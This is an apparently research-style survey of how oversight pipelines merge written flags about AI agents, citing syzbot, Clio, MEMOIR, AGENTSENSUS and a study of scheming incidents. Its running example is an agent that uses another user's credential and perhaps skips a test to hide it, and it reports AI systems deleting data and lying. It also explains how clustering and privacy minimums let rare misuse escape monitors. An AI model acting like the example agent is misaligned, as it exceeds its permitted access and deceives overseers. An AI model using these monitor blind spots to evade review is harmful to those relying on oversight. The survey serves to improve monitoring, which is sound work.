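Sorting by symptom remains the practical choice for very large numbers of crashes. Google's syzbot service continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel and reports the bugs it finds. *syzbot reporting less duplicates* (2021), a message to kernel developers, describes a rule that groups all kinds of bad memory access in the same function into one cluster, with separate clusters for hangs and stalls. The rule is based on an analysis of earlier duplicates, but it also merges different bugs that cause bad memory accesses in the same function.

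In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues reviewed 140 research projects and working systems in September 2026 and analyzed 6,946 fixed syzbot bugs. They call deduplication "automated but imperfect" and warn that a wrongly merged report hides a distinct bug. Finding the root cause still takes an expert, and no existing tool does it as fast as fuzzers produce crashes.

In their data, the symptom was an unreliable guide to the cause. In 10.3% of cases, the fix changed code outside the directory where the crash occurred. One crash appeared in code that reads file-system settings, but the fault was two subsystems away, in how several security modules combined their results. About a quarter of the reports described symptoms that looked fairly harmless, such as a warning or a hang. For 10.8% of those, or roughly 200 bugs, the fix changed code that matters for memory safety, where mistakes can let an attacker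 take control. Not all 200 were necessarily dangerous, but sorting by symptom would have grouped them with ordinary warnings.

According to Google's documentation, syzbot merges every similar-looking crash into an existing bug for as long as that bug is open. A false merge could therefore hide a second bug with the same symptom until the first is closed. Bai and colleagues found that the median bug took 35 days to fix and that 13% took more than a year. Once the first bug is closed, syzbot can report similar crashes again, but it will find the second bug only if that bug causes another crash.

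### Splitting reports and the one-fix rule

Reviewers' flags are more like the reports in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, October 2026) than like crash reports, which machines produce in a fixed format. In that study, language models searched for security flaws and described them in prose. The researchers tested 24 configurations, each consisting of a model and the software that runs it, on one codebase, a gateway that passes requests to AI providers. The gateway's flaws were not public. Each configuration searched about 150 files twice.

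The models described the same flaw in different words and at different locations, and some reports contained several flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde call the matching of these reports the hardest part of scaling up their study. They did it in stages:

1. Each model reviewed its own reports and kept only those that it still considered correct.
2. The researchers' system split reports that bundled several flaws into atomic claims, each about one thing, and kept a link from every claim to its parent report.
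3. It used the file, line, title and description to look for possible matches on a shared list of known flaws.
4. A separate pass assigned each claim to an existing entry or proposed a new one, and further reviews settled disputed matches.
5. A model from a different family reviewed each new entry, and a working demonstration had to confirm it.

Splitting a compound report matters because its claims can belong in different groups. Suppose a leaf reports that an agent "retried after several permission errors, once with a credential from another user's file, and then skipped a failing test". If the middle node files this under retries, it loses the credential and the skipped test. If it splits the report first, each claim can go to the right group. But splitting also hides how the claims might be connected. The agent may have skipped the test to conceal what it had done with the credential,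 which nobody would suspect from reading the claims separately. The parent link lets a reader put them back together.

Two rules determined which claims were the same, and they can give different counts. When a model reviewed its own reports, its instructions defined a duplicate as the same vulnerability in the same place and added, "Same class in a different location is NOT a duplicate." The later audit of the whole list used what Galea Curmi and Wilde call the one-fix rule. They don't define it, but the name suggests that claims count as one problem if one fix resolves them. If two routes into a program lack the same check, the location rule counts two problems, but the one-fix rule would count one if a single shared check could protect both routes.

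Their worked example shows how hard counting fixes can be. The gateway let callers send requests carrying the provider's credentials to any server they chose. An outdated route skipped the destination check, the check covered only one spelling of a field, and the gateway trusted local addresses when no list of trusted addresses had been set. It also followed redirects automatically. The researchers treat all this as one flaw because the gateway had no single check on the final address. But their recommended fix includes two separate changes, adding that check and turning off automatic redirects, so another reviewer could reasonably have counted two flaws, or even four.

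Even so, both rules are much stricter than sorting by type. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 distinct security root causes, 91 of them critical or high in severity, which fall into 11 broad categories. One category contains 55 flaws that, like the one in the example, involve requests to the wrong server. A list merged by category would have 11 lines, and a developer who fixed one of those 55 flaws might cross off the whole line with 54 still open.

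Of the 265 root causes, 38 (14.3%) were each found by only one model. The configuration with the widest coverage, GLM-5.3, found 160 in its two runs (60.4%), so using many reviewers clearly helped. But a flaw that only one model reports has at most a few reports behind it, and a single bad merge could remove it from the list. The 14.3% also depends on the merging, because two descriptions of one flaw, if left separate, might each have counted as a flaw that only one model found. The researchers audited the list for such errors, and in a related set of rejected or uncertain records they reduced 25 entries to 19.

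### Losses from filtering and losses from merging

Galea Curmi and Wilde also audited 1,350 reports that 12 of the models had discarded when reviewing their own reports. The models had recorded no verdict on 118 of these and had explicitly rejected the other 1,232. Later review judged 680 (55%) of the rejected reports to be correct.

Some of those rejections did no harm, because the model had kept another report of the same flaw. The researchers therefore counted distinct problems within each run, including ordinary defects and security flaws. The runs had kept 3,979 confirmed problems and completely lost 455, or about one in ten. Other runs had found most of the lost problems. Review and testing left 84 groups of rejected reports as candidates for the shared list. An audit then split the compound reports and compared everything again, matching repeats to 55 existing entries and identifying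 27 new problems. All 27 passed an independent review and two separate demonstrations. Without the final comparison, the researchers might have counted three times as many new problems as there were.

The 27 findings are mainly evidence about filtering, in which a reviewer judges a report to be wrong and discards it. In a merging loss, nobody judges the report to be wrong, but it becomes part of a record about something else. The two losses can look almost identical to the top node. If a middle node rejects the credential flag as a false alarm, the top node reads about retries in 231 sessions. If the middle node merges the flag, the top node reads about 232. Somebody has to reread the rejected reports to find a filtering loss, and the members of accepted groups to find a merging loss. Galea Curmi and Wilde looked for filtering losses when they audited rejected reports.

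One step can cause both losses. The models in this study could reject a report either as false or as a duplicate, and the published totals don't separate the two, so some of the 27 may have been false merges. An oversight tree should record the reason for each rejection, because the remedies differ. Wrongly rejecting a report as false calls for a better judge of evidence, while a false merge calls for a better merge key.

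### Sameness depends on what the reader will do

Which of the four tests is right depends on the reader. A manager who wants to know how often agents retry after permission errors needs the same-symptom test, which gives the correct count of 232. An engineer who maintains the retry code needs the same-fix test. A security officer needs to know that in one of the 232 flags an agent used another person's credential, and has to revoke the credential, find out what the agent did with it and tell its owner. Those steps don't make sense for the other 231 flags.

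More generally, this suggests merging two flags only if the reader would respond to both in the same way. Microsoft learned something similar from its buckets. *Why don't you know what caused the problem?* explains that the company could send a user advice about a crash only through the crash's bucket. If a bucket contained several problems, no single reply would help everyone, so Microsoft rarely replied.

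The rule is broader than the same-fix test because a response can also deal with something that has already happened. A ban on retries would prevent both kinds of retry in future, so the same-fix test could group all 232 flags together, but someone would still have to revoke the exposed credential. If several people will read a tree's report and act on it differently, no single merged list will suit them all, so the node should keep the flags separate and group them differently for each reader.

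One objection is that nobody knows the cause or the right fix at the time of the merge. The crash evidence largely supports this. Klees and colleagues could sort crashes by fix only because developers had spent years writing the fixes, and root-cause analysis of kernel bugs still needs experts. The short flags that a middle node reads will often contain too little information to identify the cause or the fix.

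But choosing a response often takes less knowledge than finding a cause. The authorization field alone shows that somebody must revoke the credential, whatever led the agent to use it. The objection is stronger where a serious problem looks exactly like a harmless one, as with the kernel warnings whose fixes changed memory-safety code. No merge key based on visible symptoms could have separated the serious warnings from the harmless ones. Investigating each flag before merging, as Adobe did with its alerts, would help if the tree has the resources to do it.

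Otherwise the merge has to be provisional. Microsoft kept its kernel crash data for six months so it could re-sort old reports whenever its rules improved. A middle node can likewise re-sort its 232 retry flags when someone learns more about the causes, but only if it has stored them all instead of replacing them with a single sentence.

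## How does a rare anomaly disappear into a common benign group?

The credential flag can disappear without anyone judging it harmless. Systems that group written records usually compare the texts, form clusters, label each cluster with a name or an example, and drop or combine clusters that are too small. Each of these steps can hide the flag, and the risk recurs at every further layer of the tree. Averaging severity ratings or capping the length of a list can also hide it.

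### Similarity scores and shared wording

To compare two texts, a program first turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The simplest kind counts how often each word occurs. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two vectors **a** and **b** point in the same direction:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

For word counts, the score runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). Suppose a middle node groups two flags if they score at least 0.8, and three leaves wrote the following:

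| Flag | Wording | Similarity to the first flag |
|---|---|---|
| First retry flag | The agent hit a permission error and retried with its own credential | 1.00 |
| Credential flag | The agent hit a permission error and retried with another user's credential | 0.83 |
| Second retry flag | Access failed, so the agent simply tried again with its own token | 0.42 |

Each flag has 12 distinct words. The credential flag shares ten of them with the first flag, so it scores 10/12 and passes the threshold. The second retry flag describes the same harmless conduct as the first but shares only five words, so it falls below the threshold. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because any value low enough to admit the second retry flag also admits the credential flag.

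A common refinement, TF-IDF, gives a word more weight if few of the texts contain it. If all 231 retry flags used the first wording, "another" and "user's" would count so heavily that the credential flag would fall far below 0.8. But a harmless flag that named a rarely used database would stand out too, because TF-IDF measures how unusual a word is, not how serious it is. Embeddings can represent "retried" and "tried again" as similar in meaning, but they still reduce the comparison to one number, and the credential flag has a lot in common with the others.

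### Chaining

Raising the threshold to 0.9 separates the credential flag from the first retry flag. But suppose another leaf reports that an agent "hit a permission error and retried with its user's credential", meaning the login of the person it was working for. The agent may or may not have been allowed to use that login. If this flag opens with the same words as the other two, it differs from each by a single word, so it scores 11/12, or 0.92, with both.

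If the node links every pair that passes and treats all connected flags as one group, the third flag acts as a bridge and puts the credential flag back in the same group as the retries. Statisticians call this method single linkage and the effect chaining. Large groups are especially prone to chaining because each member is another possible bridge.

Complete linkage avoids the problem by requiring every pair in a group to pass, though it leaves more duplicates unmerged. Using a language model to judge the pairs doesn't remove the risk. The model might reasonably match an agent's own credential with its user's, and its user's with another user's. The node would still have to decide whether those two matches justify a group of three.

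### Why k-means gives one odd flag little weight

The k-means algorithm doesn't compare flags in pairs. Someone chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for the clusters that minimize the total squared distance between the points and the centers of their clusters:

$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in C_j} \lVert \mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_j\rVert^2$$

Here C_j is the jth cluster, and μ_j is its center, the average of its points. The algorithm assigns every point to the nearest center, however far away it is, then recalculates the centers and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

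Imagine the flags as points on a line. The retry flags come in two common wordings, with 116 flags at position 0 and 115 at position 1. The credential flag is at position 5. With k = 2, there are two plausible results:

| First cluster | Second cluster | J |
|---|---|---|
| All 231 retry flags | The credential flag | 57.7 |
| 116 retry flags | 115 retry flags and the credential flag | 15.9 |

The second result is much better by this measure. Its two clusters separate two wordings of the same harmless finding, and including the credential flag in one of them moves that cluster's center only from 1 to 1.03. The credential flag is four times as far from its nearest neighbors as the two wordings are from each other, but over a hundred small distances together outweigh one large one. The flag would have to lie beyond about 8.6 to get its own cluster.

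A third cluster would solve the problem in this example. But real flags also vary by tool, programming language and the reviewer's habits, and any of these common variations could take up the next cluster instead. Because k-means squares the distances, a flag that is very different from the rest can still get its own cluster. The credential flag is less likely to, since it looks so much like the others.

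### How Clio groups conversations

These steps come together in a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it in unusual detail, down to the prompts. Clio works as follows:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted overall. The answer is at most two sentences long and leaves out names and other private details.
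2. A second model turns each answer into an embedding of 768 numbers, and k-means clusters the embeddings.
3. A language model writes a two-sentence description of each cluster and a name of at most ten words.
4. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or user accounts, and a model removes any whose description contains private information.
5. Language models arrange the remaining clusters under broader ones, which can reduce thousands of clusters to a few dozen headings.

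The researchers estimate that processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49. They tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations from 20 known categories, and it placed 94% in the right one. It placed 84% correctly in a test on 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects in 18 categories. Each category had about a thousand conversations, so these are good tests of whether Clio finds common topics, but they can't show what happens to a topic that occurs once.

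If an oversight tree processed its flags this way, the credential flag could be lost at the first step. A model asked what the agent did might answer that the agent "retried after a permission error", and the embedding of that answer would contain no trace of the other user's credential. Tamkin and colleagues point out that the choice of question influences which conversations are close together. Asking whose access the agent used would easily separate this flag, but someone would have to think to ask it.

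Anthropic keeps Clio's exact values of k secret. According to Tamkin and colleagues, knowing these values could help someone work out how much coordinated activity could probably take place without appearing as a distinct cluster. A kind of misuse therefore needs a certain volume before Clio is likely to show it separately, as the example of points on a line suggests.

### Representatives and group names

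Once the credential flag is in the large group, the group's representative will probably describe a retry. A member chosen at random is harmless 231 times out of 232. The member closest to the center is harmless in all but very unusual groups.

In Clio's naming step, the model receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it to show what makes the cluster different. The sample would include the credential flag about 22% of the time in a cluster of 232, but only 5% of the time in a cluster of 1,000. Even when the flag is included, the prompt instructs the model to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries rather than one or two. This is sensible for naming a group, but it keeps a lone exception out of the name.

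The prompts for broader clusters, by contrast, slightly favor names that clearly describe harmful behavior. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns outside researchers that names tend to stress the most concerning conversations in a cluster. That tendency might keep the credential flag visible if the flag happened to be in the sample. But it also exaggerates ordinary behavior, so that agreeing with a user becomes "uncritical sycophancy". Readers who have learned to expect exaggeration may then discount an accurate name.

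According to the same guidance, if a question requires Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. Leaves with such an instruction would add many more trivial flags to the harmless group, making a serious one easier to miss. Anthropic recommends allowing an explicit answer such as "nothing notable".

A broad group name can hide differences among the items in the group. Anthropic staff reviewed 183 clusters and found the names accurate for 99% of those from ordinary conversations and 96% of those from conversations that safety tools had flagged. Among the clusters of flagged conversations, the most common fault was a name that was too general about the type of harm.

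Cluster names get broader at higher levels of the hierarchy. In one published example, a question about philosophy and a question about reducing the load on a graphics processor both end up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". This happens partly because Clio prompts the model to merge the most similar names until roughly a target number remain, and then to assign each lower cluster to the best available heading. An unusual cluster has to go under one of these headings even if none of them suits it.

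A broad name also makes the mistake harder to check. A second reviewer who compared all 232 flags with the name "Agents retried after permission errors" would find nothing wrong. If the group were named "Agents retried with their own credentials", the same review would expose the credential flag, because that name is false of it. Anthropic's staff did this kind of check on 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

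In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to force the names of failure clusters to be specific. They gave pairs of AI agents puzzles in which each agent had only part of the information, then collected 700 written descriptions of failures. After converting these to TF-IDF vectors and sorting them into 16 clusters with k-means, they had a language model name the clusters without using generic words such as "verify", "share", "communicate" and "calculation". The researchers feared that without this ban, the model might label every failure on the spatial puzzles "verification" and erase the differences they wanted to find.

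The resulting names are fairly informative. A reader who sees "moved_without_confirming_layout" or "stated_incorrect_availability_times" at least knows what to look for. But the rule was harder to enforce than it sounds. One name, "failed_to_verify_triangle_existence", contains the banned word "verify", and six of the 16 use some form of "confirm", which means nearly the same thing.

The rule also comes too late to help a unique failure. All 700 descriptions went into the 16 clusters, the smallest of which had 19, so a failure that happened only once could not have its own name. A similar ban in an oversight tree might change "permission problems" to "retried with own credential after denial". That name would describe the 231 retries better, but the credential flag would still be hidden in the group until somebody checked.

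### Minimum group sizes and privacy

Even if every earlier step works and the credential flag gets its own accurately named cluster, a minimum group size of two would remove it. Better clustering makes this loss more likely, because the minimum excludes a flag only when it is alone in its cluster.

Clio's minimum is justified because it helps protect privacy. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account for the public, explains that topics few people raise might be specific to individuals, and that publishing them could expose those people. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, measured a related risk by planting fake email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted examples, they revealed at least one planted string for 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

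Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and masked anything that looked like a planted string or personal identifier. The leaks stopped, but the minimum size cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 missing clusters, 41% of the total, had contained only about 7% of the planted strings. Since the strings were scattered at random, these clusters probably held a similarly small share of the conversations. It's unclear how much protection the minimum added, because Mehta did not test the two measures separately and the masking was designed to catch strings like the planted ones.

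Differential privacy makes the conflict exact. It is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record can barely change what a system publishes. In its strictest form, a system M satisfies the guarantee if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose ε = 1 and the system would mistakenly report the use of another person's credential in one run out of 1,000 when no flag mentioned it. If one flag did mention it, the system could report it in at most about 2.7 runs out of 1,000. A system with this guarantee cannot reliably report an anomaly that only one flag mentions, however good its clustering is.

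*Urania* (2025) combines differential privacy with clusters arranged like Clio's, with about 4,000 summaries under roughly 70 headings. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) evaluates private summaries partly by whether they avoid "rare-record" details, so a summary that mentioned the credential flag would rate worse. That standard is reasonable for a public report, but a safety reviewer wants nearly the opposite.

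Anthropic handles this conflict by omitting the minimum sizes and the final privacy check when it runs Clio for safety work. Staff can trace the results of those runs back to individual accounts. To compensate, the company lets only a small number of authorized people see the results. An oversight tree could likewise apply a minimum size only to what it publishes, so that its own security staff still see the smallest groups.

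Even without the minimum, Clio is poorly suited to detecting rare events. Tamkin and colleagues, who designed it, call it "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse. They list this as an inherent limit of its design and add that Clio can't prove a behavior is absent. They treat its clusters as leads for further investigation, and Anthropic uses other classifiers to examine individual conversations.

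Clio is good at finding what those classifiers miss. In one case, it exposed a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce search-engine spam, though none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. If a tool like this is the only route to the top of an oversight tree, the tree risks missing a single serious case because nothing else checks for one.

### Clio after 2024

Anthropic piloted the system with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, before renaming it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the researchers saw only the final categories and the percentage of conversations in each. A badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and these errors were "hard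 to catch" because nobody could read the original conversations.

The current system also merges some clusters that are too small to publish, and Anthropic says that, as a result, "some released clusters combine distinct activities". For someone looking for rare events, this can be worse than dropping the small clusters, because a merged cluster is counted under another heading and doesn't leave the gap in the totals that a dropped one would.

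The system also assigns each conversation to a single cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. These conversations pose the same problem as an unsplit compound report.

Before releasing the pilot data, Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify users. They couldn't, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially", which should protect privacy better but also hide more small clusters.

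Anthropic's analysis of privacy threats describes how a reader can infer a withheld category from the published ones. If a cluster of 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, a reader can work out that the remaining one was high. Anthropic has to consider whether such a gap could expose someone. In an oversight tree, telling the top node that 240 flags came in and the groups below account for 239 would help it notice the missing flag.

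### How losses add up across layers

A flag that escapes all of this at one layer has to escape it again at the next. If a distinct flag survives each layer with probability s, meaning that it reaches the next node as a separate item, then it survives L layers with probability

$$P(\text{survives } L \text{ layers}) = s^L$$

| Survival at each layer | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers | After 5 layers |
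|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |

Three layers that each keep 90% of the distinct flags lose more than a quarter of them overall, though 90% may look acceptable to someone testing a single node. To keep 95% through three layers, each layer would have to keep about 98.3%.

The formula assumes that s is the same for every flag and every layer, and that surviving one layer doesn't change the odds at the next. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Suppose half of the distinct flags are easy to recognize and always survive, while the other half survive each layer 80% of the time. The average survival rate at the first layer is 90%, from which the formula predicts that 73% of the flags will survive three layers. The actual figure is 76%, but that combines all of the easy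 flags with only 51% of the hard ones, so the formula's estimate is much too high for the hard flags. The credential flag is a hard one because it shares most of its wording with harmless flags.

Layers that use the same model and the same instructions may make the same judgments. If they always do, a flag that the first layer keeps separate will pass every later layer too, and survival stays at 90% however deep the tree is.

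One layer can also make the next more likely to lose the flag, even when it passes the flag on. A middle node might send the credential flag upward on its own line but shorten it to "retried after a permission error, high severity". The top node would then have little basis for separating it from the other retries. The groups also grow on the way up. At the middle node, the flag is one of about 24, so someone who opened ten at random would have a 42% chance of finding it, compared with about 4% at the top node.

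Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, derive a formula of the same shape for a different quantity. In their theory, agents cast yes-or-no votes, and a vote's bias μ measures how much better than chance it is, so that the probability of a correct vote is (1 + μ)/2. If a vote passes through L unreliable relays that add no new evidence, and each preserves a fraction γ of the bias, then

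$$\mu_L = \gamma^L \mu_0$$

A vote that is correct 90% of the time has μ₀ = 0.8. With γ = 0.9, its accuracy falls to 79% after three relays. These numbers don't apply to merging, because repeated relaying moves a vote's accuracy toward 50%, while repeated merging removes a flag altogether. The relay formula also assumes that the errors at each step are independent.

Their theory has a more hopeful result for trees in which each node takes a majority vote of the nodes below. A weak signal can grow from layer to layer if

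$$\alpha_\rho = \gamma\,\bigl(\rho + (1-\rho)\,g_b\bigr) > 1$$

Here g_b is the boost that a majority vote of b nodes gives to a weak signal, which is 1.5 for three nodes. The correlation ρ is the probability that sibling nodes all cast one shared vote instead of judging independently. With γ = 0.9, the total is 1.26 when ρ = 0.2, so the signal grows, but 0.99 when ρ = 0.8, so it fades toward chance. Liu and colleagues support this with proofs and simulations of the model, not with experiments on real AI agents.

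This amplification doesn't help the credential flag, because it requires several nodes to have evidence about the same question, and only one leaf read the session in which the agent took the credential. If the ten leaves under a middle node voted on whether any agent had taken a credential, the result could easily be nine to one against, with the nine reporting honestly on what they had read. Like the relayed vote, a finding with a single witness can only get weaker unless somebody adds evidence along the way. A middle node could do that by opening the session behind any flag that doesn't quite fit its group before deciding where to put it.

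## How well do embeddings and language models merge written findings?

Opening the session behind every odd flag takes time, so most systems that merge written findings compare only the texts. They usually combine an embedding search, which is fast but crude, with a language model that reads the likely matches. The pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model splits each report into single claims, each worded so that it makes sense on its own.
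2. An embedding model turns each claim into a vector, and a program retrieves the stored claims with the highest cosine similarity to it.
3. A language model reads the new claim beside the retrieved ones and decides whether any of them reports the same thing.
4. If one does, the program keeps one of the two texts, or a model writes a new text to replace both.

The search reduces the number of comparisons the model has to make. Without it, the model would need 28,680 comparisons to check every pair of the 240 flags about coding agents, and about 385 million for Paina and colleagues' 27,737 findings. If the search returns only the five closest claims, the model makes at most five comparisons for each new flag.

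### Wrong merges and lost details

A false merge in step 3 can lose a finding, but so can step 4, even when the flags were right to merge. For example, two reviewers might flag the same retry. One writes that the agent "retried with a credential from another user's file", and the other writes only that it "retried after a permission error". Merging these flags is correct because both describe one event. But if only the vaguer text is kept, the detail about the credential is lost. Someone who audits only whether the merged flags belong together will miss the loss.

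*AGENTSENSUS* (Pan, 2026) measured both errors in a simulation where language models play the characters of four stories: two classical Chinese novels, *Hamlet* and a timeline of the war between Russia and Ukraine. All the characters share one memory store. If ten officers attend a war council, the store should hold one record that lists ten owners, instead of the ten nearly identical records that older designs would hold.

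The system compares each new statement with the whole store and passes a language model up to five candidates with a cosine similarity above 0.70. In a single call, the model either names a matching record or returns no match. After a match, the system combines the two lists of owners and keeps the shorter text.

A cut-off of 0.70 is fairly low, which makes sense when a model reads the candidates afterwards. The limit of five could cause more trouble in a store full of similar flags. Suppose the store holds the 231 ordinary retry flags and the credential flag, and another reviewer reports the same credential retry in different words. If five of the ordinary flags score higher than the true match, the model never reads it, and will either leave a duplicate or wrongly match the new flag to one of the five.

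The four simulations made 1,102 merges. The logs preserved both texts for only 147 of them (13%), so Pan could check only those:

| What went wrong | Merges out of 147 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The merge joined distinct events | 5 | 3% |
| The surviving text lost a named character | 44 | 30% |
| The lost name was the party that gave the order | 18 | 12% |

The cases in the last row are also counted in the row above it. The table covers only the merges that happened to be visible in the logs, from a single run of each story, so the percentages may not hold for the other 955 merges, let alone for reviewers' flags. Among the merges that Pan could check, lost names were almost nine times as common as wrong decisions.

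The rule about shorter texts tends to remove whoever gave an order, because "X ordered Y to do Z" is longer than "Y did Z". In one merge, a record that Emperor Xian had ordered a general to ride out with 300 cavalry became a record that the general rode out. In another, a record that President Zelenskyy had authorized two Ukrainian agencies to nominate liaison officers became one that mentioned only the agencies. The equivalent detail in a flag about an AI agent is the authorization field.

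Pan's quality scores did not reveal these losses. Language models rated how well each story held together and how closely it followed the original plot. Stories from the merged store scored about the same as stories from three designs that never merge records across story characters. A length check would also have missed the problem, because the median loss was only six characters of text. Two of the stories are in Chinese, where six characters can hold a name and a verb.

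Pan suggests keeping the longer text or combining the two, which would have added at most 116 characters in any merge visible in the logs, but did not test either. Combining them is safer. A reviewer might describe an ordinary retry at length while a colleague writes only "used another user's credential". Keeping the longer text would then lose the serious detail.

Keeping the shorter text could also make later false merges more likely, since records are harder to tell apart once their distinguishing details are gone. Pan did not measure this effect. Any wrong merge in this system is permanent because nothing checks the model's decision.

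### Checking a merge before accepting it

A system can instead test the new text before it replaces the old ones. Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, built a memory for AI agents that hold long conversations. From time to time, a language model takes a cluster of similar entries and writes a shorter one to replace them. The system accepts the new entry only if it passes three checks:

- At least two of three judge prompts must return the verdict "lossless". One prompt asks whether every fact, name, number, date and relation is still recoverable, another works through the originals as a checklist, and another instructs the judge to "FIND A LOST FACT". An unclear answer counts as a rejection.
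- At least 45% of the content words in the originals must survive in the new entry, so that a word search can still find it.
- The new entry must be no more than 90% as long as the originals together.

If an original entry has already proved useful for answering questions, all three judge prompts must agree before the system merges it. The system archives the originals, so it can reverse a bad merge.

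The judges and the word check catch different faults. In one case, the model merged some greetings and small talk, and two of the three judge prompts produced a verdict of lossless. But only 28% of the content words had survived, and words such as "kids", "work" and "research" were missing, so the system kept the originals. The three prompts are less independent than they look because they all go to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. If that model treats an important detail as unimportant under one prompt, it may do the same under the others.

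Anand and colleagues tested the system on ten long conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark for conversational memory. A model from a different family, Mistral-7B, then audited each change for lost information. The researchers also tried merging without the checks, and merging combined with pruning, which deletes entries outright:

| Method | Merges | Deletions | Reduction in active store | Changes that lost information | Questions no longer answerable, out of 1,120 | Relevant entries found by search |
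|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 0 | 0 | 0% | None | 0 | 58.82% |
| Merging with checks | 100 | 0 | 1.42% | 0 of 100 | 3 | 59.08% |
| Merging without checks | 100 | 0 | 1.55% | 18 of 100 | 24 | 58.81% |
| Merging and pruning without checks | 448 | 167 | 7.15% | 385 of 615 | 65 | 59.52% |

The checks clearly helped, but finding no losses in 100 audited merges is still consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 3%. Three questions could no longer be answered even though the audit found nothing wrong, so either the auditor missed something or the merged entries had become harder to find. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their supplementary files lack the log of accepted merges and the audit records, so nobody else can recheck the 100 verdicts yet.

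Pruning did much worse. In separate audits of two pruning rules, 84% and 64% of the deletions lost information. A node that keeps one representative flag and discards the rest is pruning in this sense, even if its designers call the step deduplication.

The most destructive method, which lost information in 63% of its changes, also had the best search score. Someone who tuned the system on that score alone would therefore choose it. As with Pan's story ratings, a measure of overall quality can stay level or rise while individual details are lost.

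### What the checks cost

Merging reduced the store by only 1.42%, from 163,680 tokens to 161,356, or about 23 tokens per merge. The checks avoided 18 audited losses and lowered the saving by only about 8%, since 100 merges without them saved just 213 more tokens. Anand and colleagues attribute the small reduction mainly to the conversations, which contain little repetition.

Because both methods made 100 merges, the comparison doesn't show how many other merges the checks would have blocked. A small pilot on two conversations suggests that this number can matter. Requiring two of the three judge prompts to agree allowed four merges, while requiring all three allowed none.

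The space saved by merging depends heavily on repetition. In one of the novels Pan tested, turning merging off made the store 3.1 times as large, because many characters had witnessed the same events. An oversight tree whose leaves read separate sessions is more like the conversations than the stories. A merged record that kept the session, resource and outcome from each of its 240 flags would be nearly as long as the originals.

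MEMOIR's word check would also need changing before a tree could use it. The check calculates coverage as

$$\kappa(C,z)=\frac{\sum_x \min\bigl(f_C(x),\,f_z(x)\bigr)}{\sum_x f_C(x)}$$

where f_C(x) is the number of times word x occurs in the original entries and f_z(x) is the number of times it occurs in the merged text. Because the formula counts repetitions, replacing two identical entries with one gives 0.5, which passes the threshold of 0.45. Replacing three identical entries with one gives 0.33, which fails, although no information has gone. A node using this formula could never reduce 231 near-identical retry flags to one line. Counting each distinct word once would fix that, and the word "another" from the credential flag would still count as missing.

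But the percentage of distinct words kept is a weak safeguard against losing one rare detail. A merged text could omit "another user's" and keep almost every other distinct word in the group. The prompt for finding a lost fact is better suited to this case, provided the judge reads all the originals.

### Deduplicating reports of AI incidents

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, worked with material much closer to reviewers' flags than stories and chat memories are. They collected posts on X in which people shared screenshots or transcripts of AI systems misbehaving, for example by deleting files or lying to a user. A language model scored each post for evidence of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer did not intend) or related behavior. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 895 posts scored at least 5 out of 9.

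Many of these posts described the same incidents, so the researchers deduplicated them in three stages:

| Stage | Rule | Groups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | Cluster posts whose summaries have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.45 | 809 |
| Same product and action | Join clusters that share an AI product and a type of action, fall within 60 days and have an average similarity of at least 0.15 | 690 |
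| Review | Inspect every group of three or more posts and correct mistakes | 698 |

The similarity scores come from TF-IDF word weights, so the method is simpler than an embedding search followed by a language model. The researchers added the product-and-action rule because two people can describe one incident in very different words. With a similarity threshold as low as 0.15, whether two descriptions are merged depends mostly on the product and the action, which together form a merge key, such as "Claude" and "deleted data".

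That key joined six unrelated incidents. In one, Claude deleted an app's directory, and in others it deleted a database, user accounts, recorded call data and a Downloads folder. In the sixth, a script deleted about ten times as many bookmarks as the user intended. The incidents spanned 67 days despite a 60-day limit, because the limit applied only to pairs of clusters and the program had chained several acceptable pairs together. The review split the group into six.

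Another correction seems to have gone too far. The review split five posts about Replit, a coding platform, into five incidents. According to the researchers' own descriptions, two of the posts reported the same deleted production database, two reported the same wiped codebase, and one was a round-up of several agents' mistakes. Splitting all five removed a false merge but left at least two missed merges.

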